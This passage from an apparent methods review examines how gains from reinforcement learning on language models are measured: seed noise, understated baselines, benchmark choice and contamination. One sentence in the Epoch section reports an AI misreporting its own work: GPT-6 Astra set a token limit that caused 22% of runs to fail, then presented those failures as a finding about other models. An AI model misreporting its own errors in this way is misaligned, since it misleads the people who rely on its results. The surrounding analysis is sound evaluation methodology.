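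The paper reports a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points across seeds, but the standard deviation of a score on 30 independently answered problems can't exceed 9.1 points, so the upper figures must be ranges. The hardware effect probably includes some sampling noise. If each of the five clusters ran ten seeds, the paper's usual number for AIME, chance alone would separate the best and worst averages by four or five points.

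Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published models with one set of software, choosing the best sampling settings for each model. They averaged ten runs on AIME and three on MATH-500. A selection of their results:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, before further training | 28.7% | 22.3% | 84.9% |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7% | 24.7% | 84.2% |
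| STILL-3 | 34.7% | 24.0% | 86.6% |
| FastCuRL | 36.3% | 27.0% | 87.9% |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 30.3% | 87.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, before further training | 20.7% | 8.7% | 64.3% |
| Oat-Zero | 28.0% | 8.8% | 79.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before further training | 3.3% | 0.0% | 64.6% |
| Open Reasoner Zero | 19.7% | 15.7% | 83.9% |

Of the models that started from DeepSeek's small distilled model, only DeepScaleR showed robust gains. The Open-RS models, which had reported gains of 10 to 15 points, showed no significant improvement in the retest. Reinforcement learning on Qwen's base models worked much better, although most of the results were below those of Qwen's instruction-tuned models. Open Reasoner Zero was the exception, beating the instruction-tuned model on five of the six benchmarks. Several gains on AIME 2024 disappeared on AIME 2025. The researchers attribute this to overfitting, but contamination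 is another possible cause.

The paper's opening figure goes further and suggests that none of the new 1.5-billion-parameter models significantly outperforms its starting model. But the figure compares averages over several runs with the spread of single runs. That comparison is too strict, because an average of ten runs varies only about a third as much as a single run. DeepScaleR's 8.3-point lead on AIME 2024 is about three standard errors of sampling noise, which agrees with the paper's text.

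### Base models tested below their best

A gain also looks too large if the base model's score is underestimated. Given three worked examples, Hou's base model scored 42.3% with greedy decoding, which always chooses the most likely token, and 21.4% with sampling at temperature 1. After 80 training steps, it scored 52.6% with greedy decoding. The gain under the same conditions was therefore 10.3 points, but comparing the trained model's greedy score with the base model's sampled score would give a gain of 31.2 points, about three times as large.

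Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025), in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, compared the base scores in seven widely shared reinforcement learning papers with Qwen's official figures and with those of Hochlehnert and colleagues, a group that also included Prabhu. They found that most of the papers had substantially underreported the base scores. They suggest ordinary causes, such as a poor choice of temperature, a low token limit, a program that failed to find the answer, or a prompt without examples of the required format.

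In some cases the base model did as well as the trained one. Baobao Algorithm Notes, in *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, a blog summary of the audit, describes two of them:

- *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* rewards a model for being confident in its own answers. The base model scored poorly on GSM8K because it didn't follow the required answer format. When the prompt asked for a boxed answer instead, the base model scored higher than the trained one.
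- *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, which introduced a method called Intuitor, also uses the model's confidence as the reward. Its base score came from a prompt without worked examples. Qwen's official score for the same base model, measured with examples, matched or exceeded the trained model's.

Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that it is not entirely fair to compare a base model given examples in its prompt with a trained model given none, but argue that training that is said to improve reasoning should at least outperform a change of prompt that requires no training.

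*Spurious Rewards* reports that rewarding format alone raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 from 49.4% to 63.2%. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3% for the untrained model. Against that baseline, the gain from format rewards disappears, while random rewards still add 6.5 points and correct rewards add 14.2.

Researchers disagree widely about how good these base models are at MATH problems:

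| Base model | Audited paper | Hochlehnert and colleagues | Tu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.0% | 51.7% | 66.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4% | 64.3% | 67.7% |

The 36.0% base score comes from the paper that introduced training on a single example, where the score after training is 73.6%. The gain is 38, 22 or 7 points, depending on which base score is right.

The audit compares a base model's score from one test setup with a trained model's score from another, which is an important weakness. A better setup might also raise the trained model's score, leaving the gain unchanged. Only retesting both models in the same setup can settle this, so Chandak and colleagues ask researchers to publish trained weights and individual outputs. Their audit shows that the papers' evidence was inadequate, but it doesn't establish that the methods fail.

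A low base score also weakens the argument in *Spurious Rewards* less than it weakens claims that training improves reasoning, because Shao and colleagues argue that training brings out abilities Qwen already has.

### One test for everyone

Tu and colleagues ran base and trained models through the same test, with 32 samples per problem, one verifier, one family of prompts and the same limits on output. This is the comparison that the audit lacked. On AIME 2024, some of the results were:

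| Trained model | Originally reported | Retested | Its starting model, retested | Gain in the retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | 46.7% | 30.9% | 31.2% | −0.2 points |
| STILL-3 | 39.3% | 31.5% | 31.2% | +0.3 points |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1% | 38.5% | 31.2% | +7.4 points |
| ProRL, first version | 48.1% | 45.6% | 31.2% | +14.5 points |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 78.6% | 77.3% | 67.8% | +9.5 points |
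| DAPO, 32 billion parameters | 50.0% | 51.6% | 15.6% | +35.9 points |

The gains from Open-RS3 and STILL-3 disappeared. STILL-3 had beaten its starting model by 6 points in Hochlehnert and colleagues' test, so even averages of ten runs can be misleading. The gains from ProRL, AceReason and DAPO remained large, at 10, 18 and 28 points respectively on the newer AIME 2025.

Tu and colleagues conclude that several widely cited gaps "shrink substantially or disappear". This is true of some models, but their results don't show that developers generally exaggerate their scores. In the 14 direct comparisons between reported and retested scores, eight scores fell and six rose. The average fall was 2.2 points, or 1.1 without Open-RS3. ProRL's score fell by 8.7 points on Minerva and rose by 6.4 on AMC 2023. Some of these changes reflect different sampling settings or versions of the test.

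A measured gain can come entirely from unequal numbers of attempts. A model that solves each problem 30% of the time has a pass@5 of 83%, so a paper that compared the trained model's pass@5 with the base model's pass@1 would report a 53-point gain even if training had changed nothing. Tu and colleagues describe such mismatches as a recurring pattern.

### Answering instead of abstaining

A model can also raise its score by answering questions that it used to leave blank. Most benchmarks score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise the score but not lower it.

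Suppose a model answers 500 of 1,000 factual questions and gets 200 right. After training, it answers 950. It still gets 200 of the original 500 right, plus 45 of the 450 new ones. Its score rises from 20% to 24.5% only because it answers more questions, and its wrong answers rise from 300 to 705. A quarter-point penalty for each wrong answer would lower its total from 125 points to about 69.

Tu and colleagues compared models on factual questions in this way. Shared accuracy in the table is accuracy on the questions that all the models of that size or family attempted:

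| Model | Questions not attempted | Shared accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2,492 | 17.4% |
| The same size, distilled from R1 by supervised fine-tuning | 76 | 17.5% |
| The same size, trained by reinforcement learning | 63 | 17.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81 | 34.6% |

The 32-billion-parameter reasoning models answered almost everything without becoming more accurate on the shared questions. Supervised fine-tuning had nearly the same effect as reinforcement learning, so the change isn't specific to training with rewards. DeepSeek-R1 did become more accurate, and its confidence also matched its accuracy better than V3's did. Whether extra attempts are a fault depends on the use. A wrong guess matters little if the user can check it, but it can do harm in a medical answer.

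### A minimum standard for reporting

To guard against these problems, Tu and colleagues propose that every paper claiming a gain from RLVR should report:

1. The same sampling budget and settings for the base and trained models, a curve of accuracy against the number of samples, and results from at least three seeds with error bars.
2. The share of questions not attempted, accuracy on questions that both models attempted, and how well confidence matches accuracy. If a language model judges the answers, researchers should also score the same outputs with several versions of the judge's prompt.
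3. A check for contamination, and at least one test that shows no sign of it.

They acknowledge that this requires more compute for evaluation. Their tests took about 3,500 GPU-hours for 39 combinations of model and setting, an average of about 90 each, which is roughly half of the 192 GPU-hours for one training run in *Spurious Rewards*.

Under the standard, "three seeds" could mean testing one trained model three times or training three models. Repeated tests take little compute but don't measure the variation between training runs. Training three models with each of two methods would take about 1,150 GPU-hours at the *Spurious Rewards* rate, not counting testing. Small academic groups may have to choose between more seeds and larger models.

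### Do variants of GRPO differ by more than the noise?

Researchers have published dozens of GRPO variants. *What Broke & Why* describes each as GRPO with one or two of its five main parts changed. Most papers compare a new variant with a few others in their own setup, so an independent comparison under the same conditions is more informative.

In *DataFlex-RL*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the largest comparison of ways to choose training data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with 13 configurations on mathematics, logic and science, using the same 12 seeds for each, and averaged the results over 12 benchmarks. Plain GRPO with uniform sampling gained 7.76 points over the base model. None of the eight methods for selecting or reweighting answers differed significantly from it, and their average scores were within 0.97 points of one another. Three methods that adjusted the mix of subjects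 during training did no better than a fixed equal mix.

This seems to conflict with DAPO's 8-point gain on AIME 2024 from dynamic sampling, but the methods differ. Liang and colleagues tested a filter that keeps only groups with two or three correct answers out of five and doesn't replace the groups it drops, whereas DAPO refills the batch. DAPO's figure also comes from a 30-problem test of a larger model, so either the method or noise could explain the difference.

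Zhou's *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Math Reasoning* compares 14 algorithms on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Their averages on six mathematics benchmarks range from 45.7% to 48.9%, with GRPO at 47.8%. Zhou ranks the algorithms, but the results show no repeated training runs. *The Illusion of Diversity* gives a rough estimate of the noise: three GRPO runs on a model of the same size, also averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, had a standard deviation of 0.46 points. At that noise level, 12 equally good algorithms would typically span about 1.5 points. Zhou's top 12 span 1.7, so their order means little. Only DAPO and CISPO score somewhat below the rest.

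Zhou's gains over the untrained model also look inflated. The untrained model scored 19.6% on AIME 2024 in Zhou's test, compared with 31.2% in Tu and colleagues'. Zhou limited answers to about 8,000 tokens in training, and probably in testing too. The untrained model's median answer on AIME 2024 was over 16,000 tokens long in Tu and colleagues' test, so Zhou's limit would have cut off many of its answers. When allowed longer answers, it scored 85.0% on MATH problems, about as high as the best of Zhou's trained models. Much of the apparent gain may therefore come from learning to finish sooner.

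Evidence on one popular variant, Dr. GRPO, is mixed. It drops the division by the standard deviation and the adjustment for answer length:

| Comparison | GRPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, three runs each | 28.9% | 29.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, three runs each | 75.5% | 81.6% |
| Zhou's six-benchmark average, one result each | 47.8% | 48.6% |
| Hou's OLMo-2-1B on GSM8K, one run and two runs | 52.6% | 53.7% |

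The first two rows come from *Momentum for Reasoning* (2026), which reports standard deviations of only 0.3 to 0.4 points on MATH-500. The 6-point gap is far larger than this noise. But Shao and colleagues reached 78.5% with ordinary GRPO on the same model and test, so a weak GRPO baseline may account for about half of the gap.

Hou tested four variants, including Dr. GRPO, and concluded that their differences were within seed noise. The data don't quite support this, because the variants' averages spanned 4.0 points, while two seeds of the same variant differed by at most 1.8. But two seeds are too few to estimate the noise well, so it remains unclear whether the differences exceed it.

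Hou found a much clearer effect when the model made 32 updates from each batch of samples, so that the last updates used outdated answers. Two methods that limited the size of updates by clipping matched ordinary training, while two without clipping lost 3.5 to 6.3 points. Preventing a failure can therefore matter more than refining a method that already works.

Testing many variants at once also raises the risk of a false positive. If 19 variants all perform the same as the original, there is a 62% chance that at least one will look significantly different at the 5% level. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) corrected for this when comparing 19 variants of direct preference optimization with the original method, using five seeds each. The best variant beat the original by 4.1 points, which would have passed an ordinary significance test but failed the corrected one.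 The only significant difference was a variant that scored 11.5 points below the original.

Li also found a software error that made supposedly separate runs identical, whatever their seed. After the fix, the standard deviation between runs reached 2.0 points in one case. Several results for 7-billion-parameter models still show a standard deviation of exactly zero. One of the paper's main findings, that the ranking of methods reverses at that size, depends partly on these results.

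Identical settings don't guarantee a fair comparison, since a learning rate that suits one algorithm can make another fail. In Li's experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GRPO reached 58.0% on GSM8K, while CISPO scored 5.2%, below the untrained model's 31.2%. The CISPO score also came from earlier in training. In Zhou's comparison, CISPO finished within 1.5 points of GRPO, so Li's low CISPO score more likely reflects a poor setting or a programming error than a weakness of the algorithm.

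## How the choice of benchmarks changes the ranking of methods

Even under fair conditions and without noise, the ranking of two training methods can change when the benchmarks change. One method can be better at mathematics and worse at code, so an overall ranking depends on which tasks researchers include and how much weight they give each.

### One comparison, two winners

Cheng and colleagues compared Guru-32B, their 32B model trained on all six domains, with Open Reasoner Zero and SimpleRL, which other groups had trained from the same base, mainly on mathematics. All three took the same 17 tests with the same software and sampling settings:

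| Test | Guru-32B | Open Reasoner Zero | SimpleRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 34.9% | 47.5% | 27.2% |
| MATH-500 | 86.0% | 89.8% | 89.6% |
| GPQA (science) | 50.6% | 55.7% | 46.5% |
| SuperGPQA (science) | 43.6% | 46.1% | 37.7% |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.3% | 22.0% | 19.8% |
| HumanEval | 90.9% | 84.3% | 81.3% |
| MBPP (code) | 78.8% | 74.2% | 76.8% |
| ARC-AGI (coloured grids) | 7.6% | 2.3% | 5.3% |
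| Zebra puzzles | 45.2% | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| CodeI/O (simulation) | 12.6% | 3.8% | 9.8% |
| CruxEval, inputs (simulation) | 80.6% | 71.1% | 72.6% |
| CruxEval, outputs (simulation) | 88.8% | 82.4% | 67.8% |
| FinQA (tables) | 46.1% | 45.2% | 45.4% |
| HiTab (tables) | 82.0% | 63.3% | 69.0% |
| MultiHiertt (tables) | 55.3% | 52.8% | 52.8% |
| IFEval | 55.5% | 38.3% | 55.3% |
| LiveBench (mixed) | 34.3% | 28.8% | 28.3% |
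| Average | 54.2% | 47.5% | 46.2% |

Open Reasoner Zero scores higher than Guru on all four mathematics and science tests, and Guru scores higher on the other 13. Guru's average across the 17 tests is 6.7 points higher. Zebra puzzles account for 2.6 of those points, because Guru leads by 44.7 points on that test and each test makes up one seventeenth of the average.

The zebra result may partly reflect answer format. The test gives partial credit, so random placement on a grid with ten positions would earn about 10%. Open Reasoner Zero's score of 0.5% suggests that most of its answers were unreadable or incomplete, not just wrong.

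Second place depends even more on which benchmarks are included. Open Reasoner Zero beats SimpleRL by 1.3 points on average, and 1.2 of those points come from AIME, which has 30 problems. The ranking on AIME also differs at another model size. Among the 7B versions, Guru leads Open Reasoner Zero by 17.5% to 16.3%.

Other reasonable ways to combine the same 32B scores give Guru anything from a clear lead to a clear loss:

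| How the scores are combined | Guru's lead over Open Reasoner Zero |
|---|---|
| All 17 tests, equal weight | +6.7 points |
| Six domains, equal weight, without IFEval and LiveBench | +5.8 points |
| The median of the 17 leads | +5.5 points |
| Without zebra puzzles | +4.3 points |
| Without the five tests that closely match Guru's training data | +2.8 points |
| Mathematics and science only | −6.0 points |

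The five tests in the fifth row are zebra puzzles, ARC-AGI, CodeI/O, HiTab and MultiHiertt. Guru's training set includes new zebra puzzles and the training portions of the other four datasets.

An average meant to help someone choose a model should weight the tests by what that person will use the model for. Mathematics and science make up 4 of the 17 tests, or 24% of the published average. If a user gave them more than about 64% of the weight, Open Reasoner Zero would be the better choice. Similarly, training a model on zebra puzzles is not a flaw if the user wants it to solve them.

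If an average is meant to show which training produces better general reasoning, tasks that only one of the compared models was trained on should be left out or reported separately. Without those tasks, Guru still leads, but its lead is less than half as large. Even then, the comparison is mostly about training data, since Guru differs from its rivals mainly in the range of problems it was trained on.

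### Harder mathematics, worse Python

The choice of tests can also decide whether a change to the training data looks like an improvement. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B for 200 steps on either Guru's full mathematics data or the harder problems left after difficulty filtering. They report the best accuracy within those steps:

| Test | All mathematics problems | Filtered problems | Difference |
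|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 75.8% | 78.6% | +2.8 |
| AMC | 52.1% | 58.4% | +6.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.8% | 21.7% | +5.9 |
| HumanEval | 82.3% | 73.1% | −9.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 11.1% | 10.7% | −0.4 |
| HiTab | 56.5% | 53.5% | −3.0 |
| MultiHiertt | 32.0% | 35.5% | +3.5 |

Filtering raises scores by an average of 5.0 points on mathematics but lowers them by 4.8 points on code, so whether it appears to help depends on which of the two is tested. The average over all seven tests rises by 0.8 points, which hides both effects.

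The base model scored 72.6% on HumanEval in the transfer experiments, so the filtered run's best score was no worse. Filtering removed a gain of almost 10 points that the full data had produced. But reporting the best score hides the collapse in HumanEval accuracy after about 100 steps on the filtered data. A comparison at step 200 would have made filtering look worse.

The table shows one run of each kind, but the HumanEval result has some support from the transfer experiments, where a separate run on 3,000 filtered mathematics problems reached only 74.4%.

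### How a set of tests can mislead

When two methods score near the top of a benchmark, the benchmark is saturated and can't show which method is better. Open Reasoner Zero and SimpleRL are 0.2 points apart on MATH-500 but 20.3 points apart on AIME 2024. Newer benchmarks saturate too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. Comparing methods then requires a harder test or, if none exists, a stricter measure such as the share of problems a model solves every time.

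**No initial success.** Two methods can also look equal because neither has learned the task. Open Reasoner Zero and SimpleRL both score about 1% or less on zebra puzzles, but that doesn't show they are equally good at logic. Cheng and colleagues' puzzle generator has 20 difficulty levels, so researchers could compare methods at an easier level where the base model sometimes succeeds.

Training on a dataset's training questions can give a model an advantage on the test questions, even if none of the test questions were in its training data. Guru-32B trained on HiTab and leads Open Reasoner Zero there by 18.7 points. On FinQA, a table benchmark that Guru didn't train on, its lead is only 0.9 points, and the 7B version is 2.9 points behind. MultiHiertt is a partial exception, because Guru trained on it but leads by only 2.5 points. Researchers can keep at least one dataset in each domain out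 of training and report those scores separately.

**Picking checkpoints on the tested tasks.** Training produces a series of saved models, or checkpoints, and choosing the one that scores best on the final tests favours those that were lucky or happen to suit those tests. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and chance moves each score by about 1 point, the best will look 1.9 points better than average. Cheng and colleagues chose Guru's checkpoints by average score on 13 tasks, 11 of which are also among the final 17. They sampled new answers for the final scores, which removes some of the luck, but Guru still had an advantage that its published rivals lacked. Choosing checkpoints on separate validation questions, or fixing the number of training steps in advance, avoids this problem.

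Reporting only favourable tests can make one method look better than another that is equally good. Suppose the measured difference between two such methods varies by about 3 points from test to test. A researcher who ran 17 tests and published only the five most favourable to one method would report an average lead of about 3.3 points. Naming the tests before training and publishing every result prevents this. Zhang's preregistered experiment with leaky code tests is a good model.

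### Training on the test questions

A more radical criticism is that standard benchmarks can no longer measure progress in reinforcement learning at all. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's training questions and another on its test questions. They then tested both on the test questions and calculated what they call the oracle performance gap:

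$$\mathrm{OPG} = \frac{P_{\text{test}} - P_{\text{train}}}{P_{\text{test}}}$$

Here $P_{\text{test}}$ is the accuracy of the copy trained on the test questions (the "oracle"), and $P_{\text{train}}$ is the accuracy of the copy trained normally. The experiments used GRPO with five samples per question on instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models and averaged ten test runs. HeadQA contains questions from Spanish medical exams, and DeepScaler contains competition mathematics problems.

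| Model and benchmark | Before | Trained on training questions | Trained on test questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, MATH | 62.2% | 64.6% | 64.6% | 0.0% |
| 7B, MATH | 68.8% | 74.0% | 74.0% | −0.1% |
| 3B, GSM8K | 83.0% | 87.0% | 88.0% | 1.1% |
| 7B, GSM8K | 88.4% | 91.7% | 91.9% | 0.2% |
| 3B, DeepScaler | 33.4% | 35.2% | 35.0% | −0.8% |
| 7B, DeepScaler | 35.7% | 42.4% | 42.6% | 0.7% |
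| 3B, HeadQA | 55.0% | 67.2% | 67.6% | 0.5% |
| 7B, HeadQA | 52.2% | 75.2% | 75.6% | 0.5% |

Training with GRPO on the exact test questions gave almost no advantage. The result was similar with DAPO, and the gap was at most 1.1% on Llama-3-8B and on three further question sets. Chen, Zhang and colleagues conclude that testing on unseen questions is no longer enough to measure generalisation, and that these benchmarks "cannot reliably separate further progress".

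The measurements don't support that conclusion, because good generalisation also produces a small gap. If what a model learns from the training questions works just as well on new ones, the two copies should get similar scores. On HeadQA, training on the training questions raised the 7B model's score by 23 points, which is 98% of the gain from training on the test questions themselves.

A benchmark with a small gap can still separate methods. Suppose one method scores 60% whichever questions it trains on, and another scores 80%. Both have a gap of zero, but their scores differ by 20 points.

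The oracle also isn't the upper limit that the argument needs. After training on MATH's test questions, the 7B model still got 26% of them wrong. During GRPO training, the model received feedback only on whether its own answers were right, and it apparently didn't memorise the answers to the questions it failed. The small gap may therefore reflect how little the model memorises in five passes of GRPO more than it reflects the benchmark.

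Supervised fine-tuning produced much larger gaps, up to 36%, which Chen, Zhang and colleagues present as the normal pattern. But those runs mostly made the models worse. On MATH, the 7B model's score fell from 68.8% to 42.0% after fine-tuning on worked solutions to the training questions, and to 64.2% when it was fine-tuned on the test questions instead. A gap between two models that both got worse is a poor standard for judging GRPO. The supervised HeadQA oracles' scores also match those of the untrained models to two decimal places, which may be a copying error.

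They also argue that contamination can't explain the small gaps, because training improved the base models. But training can also improve models that have memorised test questions (see "Wrong rewards that still raise scores"), so the improvement doesn't rule out contamination.

### Three stress tests

Chen, Zhang and colleagues add three experiments to show what ordinary test scores miss.

The researchers used a language model to sort MATH problems into five levels of difficulty, then trained a separate copy of each Qwen model on each level. The five 7B copies had nearly identical average scores, from 78.6% to 80.1%. But on level 5, the hardest, the copy trained on level 5 scored 64%, while the copy trained on level 1 scored 52%, the same as the untrained model.

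This shows how an average can hide a 12-point difference, but the level-5 copy had trained on the questions used in that comparison. On new level-5 questions, it led the level-1 copy by only 2.5 points, or one question out of 40. So practice on particular questions mattered here, contrary to what the near-zero gaps suggest. The evidence that training on hard problems helps is stronger for the 3B model, whose level-5 copy led by 15 points, or six questions, on new level-5 questions.

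In the second experiment, the researchers used a text-embedding model to measure how similar problems are in meaning. They trained each Qwen model on 2,000 very similar mathematics problems and tested it on five groups of 80 problems, each less similar to the training set than the last:

| Model | Closest | Second | Third | Fourth | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, change from base | +2.25 | +1.25 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −3.75 |
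| 7B, change from base | +7.25 | +6.50 | +5.00 | +1.25 | −2.50 |

The gains shrink steadily in both models, which is reasonable evidence that narrow training helps less on distant problems. There is only weak evidence that training does harm, because the losses in the farthest group are two or three problems out of 80. The groups may also differ in difficulty.

The third experiment changed the rules of familiar problems. In one problem, the model had to add and subtract before multiplying, and find the value of $(3x-2)/(x-2)$ at $x=0$. Under this rule the numerator is $3 \times (0-2) = -6$ and the denominator is $-2$, so the answer is 3. The trained model used the ordinary rule and answered 1. The 7B model's accuracy fell from 74.8% on normal problems to 41.2% on changed ones, and the 3B model's fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. Three PhD students checked 50 of the changed problems and judged about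 95% of them solvable, so faulty problems explain little of the drop.

However, the paper gives no scores for the untrained models on the changed problems. Those models may have ignored the new rules as often as the trained ones did. If so, reinforcement learning didn't cause the failure, and the usual benchmarks didn't hide any damage from it.

The practical recommendations are more convincing than the argument about the gap. The researchers advise reporting scores by difficulty, testing on problems unlike the training data, and including problems that conflict with memorised rules. Each can reveal differences that a single average on a familiar benchmark would hide.

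### The same problem at the frontier

Rankings of the strongest models also depend on the benchmarks used. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on this index by 166 to 164. On the software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable led by 167 to 164.

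Their successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, roughly tied at the top of the index in November 2026. But Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Astra averaged 17 points less than Fable on Epoch's own work tasks. Neither model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October round of this test, in which the two older models tied at 65%. The tasks include designing graphics and planning research projects. A score is the share of the requirements for an employee's work that the model's output meets, so a model that scores 65% wouldn't necessarily be able to take over 65% of the work. Any output that met only 65% of the requirements would need to be revised or rejected. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer,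 then reported the failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October round had only 11 tasks, so one task could move an average by up to 9 points. Epoch also dropped a simple chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it. Dropping it avoids saturation but lowers the average, which complicates comparisons over time.

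A third benchmark, GDPx, gives another order. It has 206 professional tasks from the research firm SemiAnalysis, and GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first on it despite being weak at software engineering. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*) chose 11 fields where they expect frontier models to matter most, such as chip design and biology, and left out government and real estate. They think choosing fields by their share of the economy is a mistake. Which fields to include depends on what the score is for, so more accurate testing can't settle the question.

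These results compare finished models, not training methods. The models differ in pretraining, data and probably size, so a 17-point gap on office work is no evidence that one company's reinforcement learning is better than the other's.

### Choosing tests for two methods

Suppose researchers want to know whether a new method, B, teaches reasoning better than GRPO. They plan to train Qwen2.5-7B with each method on the same mathematics problems and zebra puzzles, then repeat the comparison on an OLMo model. Before training, they could choose these tests:

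| Test | What it measures | What to check on the base model first |
|---|---|---|
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | Direct improvement on mathematics | It can't complete the problems from partial text, and it solves some of them |
| New zebra puzzles, small grids | Direct improvement on an unfamiliar task | It solves perhaps 10% to 50% of them, given an example of the answer format |
| New zebra puzzles, large grids | Harder problems of the same kind | Nothing, since a score near zero is acceptable here |
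| Ordering puzzles | Transfer to another kind of logic | The training data contain none |
| Recent LiveCodeBench problems | Transfer to code | The problems are newer than its training data |
| IFBench | Loss of instruction following | Its score leaves room to fall |

MATH-500 is excluded because Qwen2.5 models show signs of having memorised part of it. The small grids are included because Qwen2.5-7B solves too few of Guru's zebra puzzles to reveal early differences between the methods. The large grids leave room for improvement if both methods master the small ones.

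The researchers would also set aside separate questions for choosing checkpoints, and write down what counts as success. They might call B the better general method only if it wins on both mathematics and zebra puzzles and loses no more than 2 points on any other test. Suppose the results, averaged over enough seeds to make the differences reliable, are:

| Test | GRPO | Method B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
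| LiveMathBench | 31% | 36% | +5 |
| Zebra puzzles, small | 88% | 89% | +1 |
| Zebra puzzles, large | 12% | 30% | +18 |
| Ordering puzzles | 22% | 21% | −1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 19% | 15% | −4 |
| IFBench | 30% | 29% | −1 |

Method B leads by 3 points on average, but without the large zebra puzzles its lead would be zero. Method B also fails the researchers' rule because of its 4-point loss on code. They could still report that B is better for training on mathematics and hard zebra puzzles, provided the OLMo results agree, and that it didn't improve reasoning on the kinds of task left out of training.
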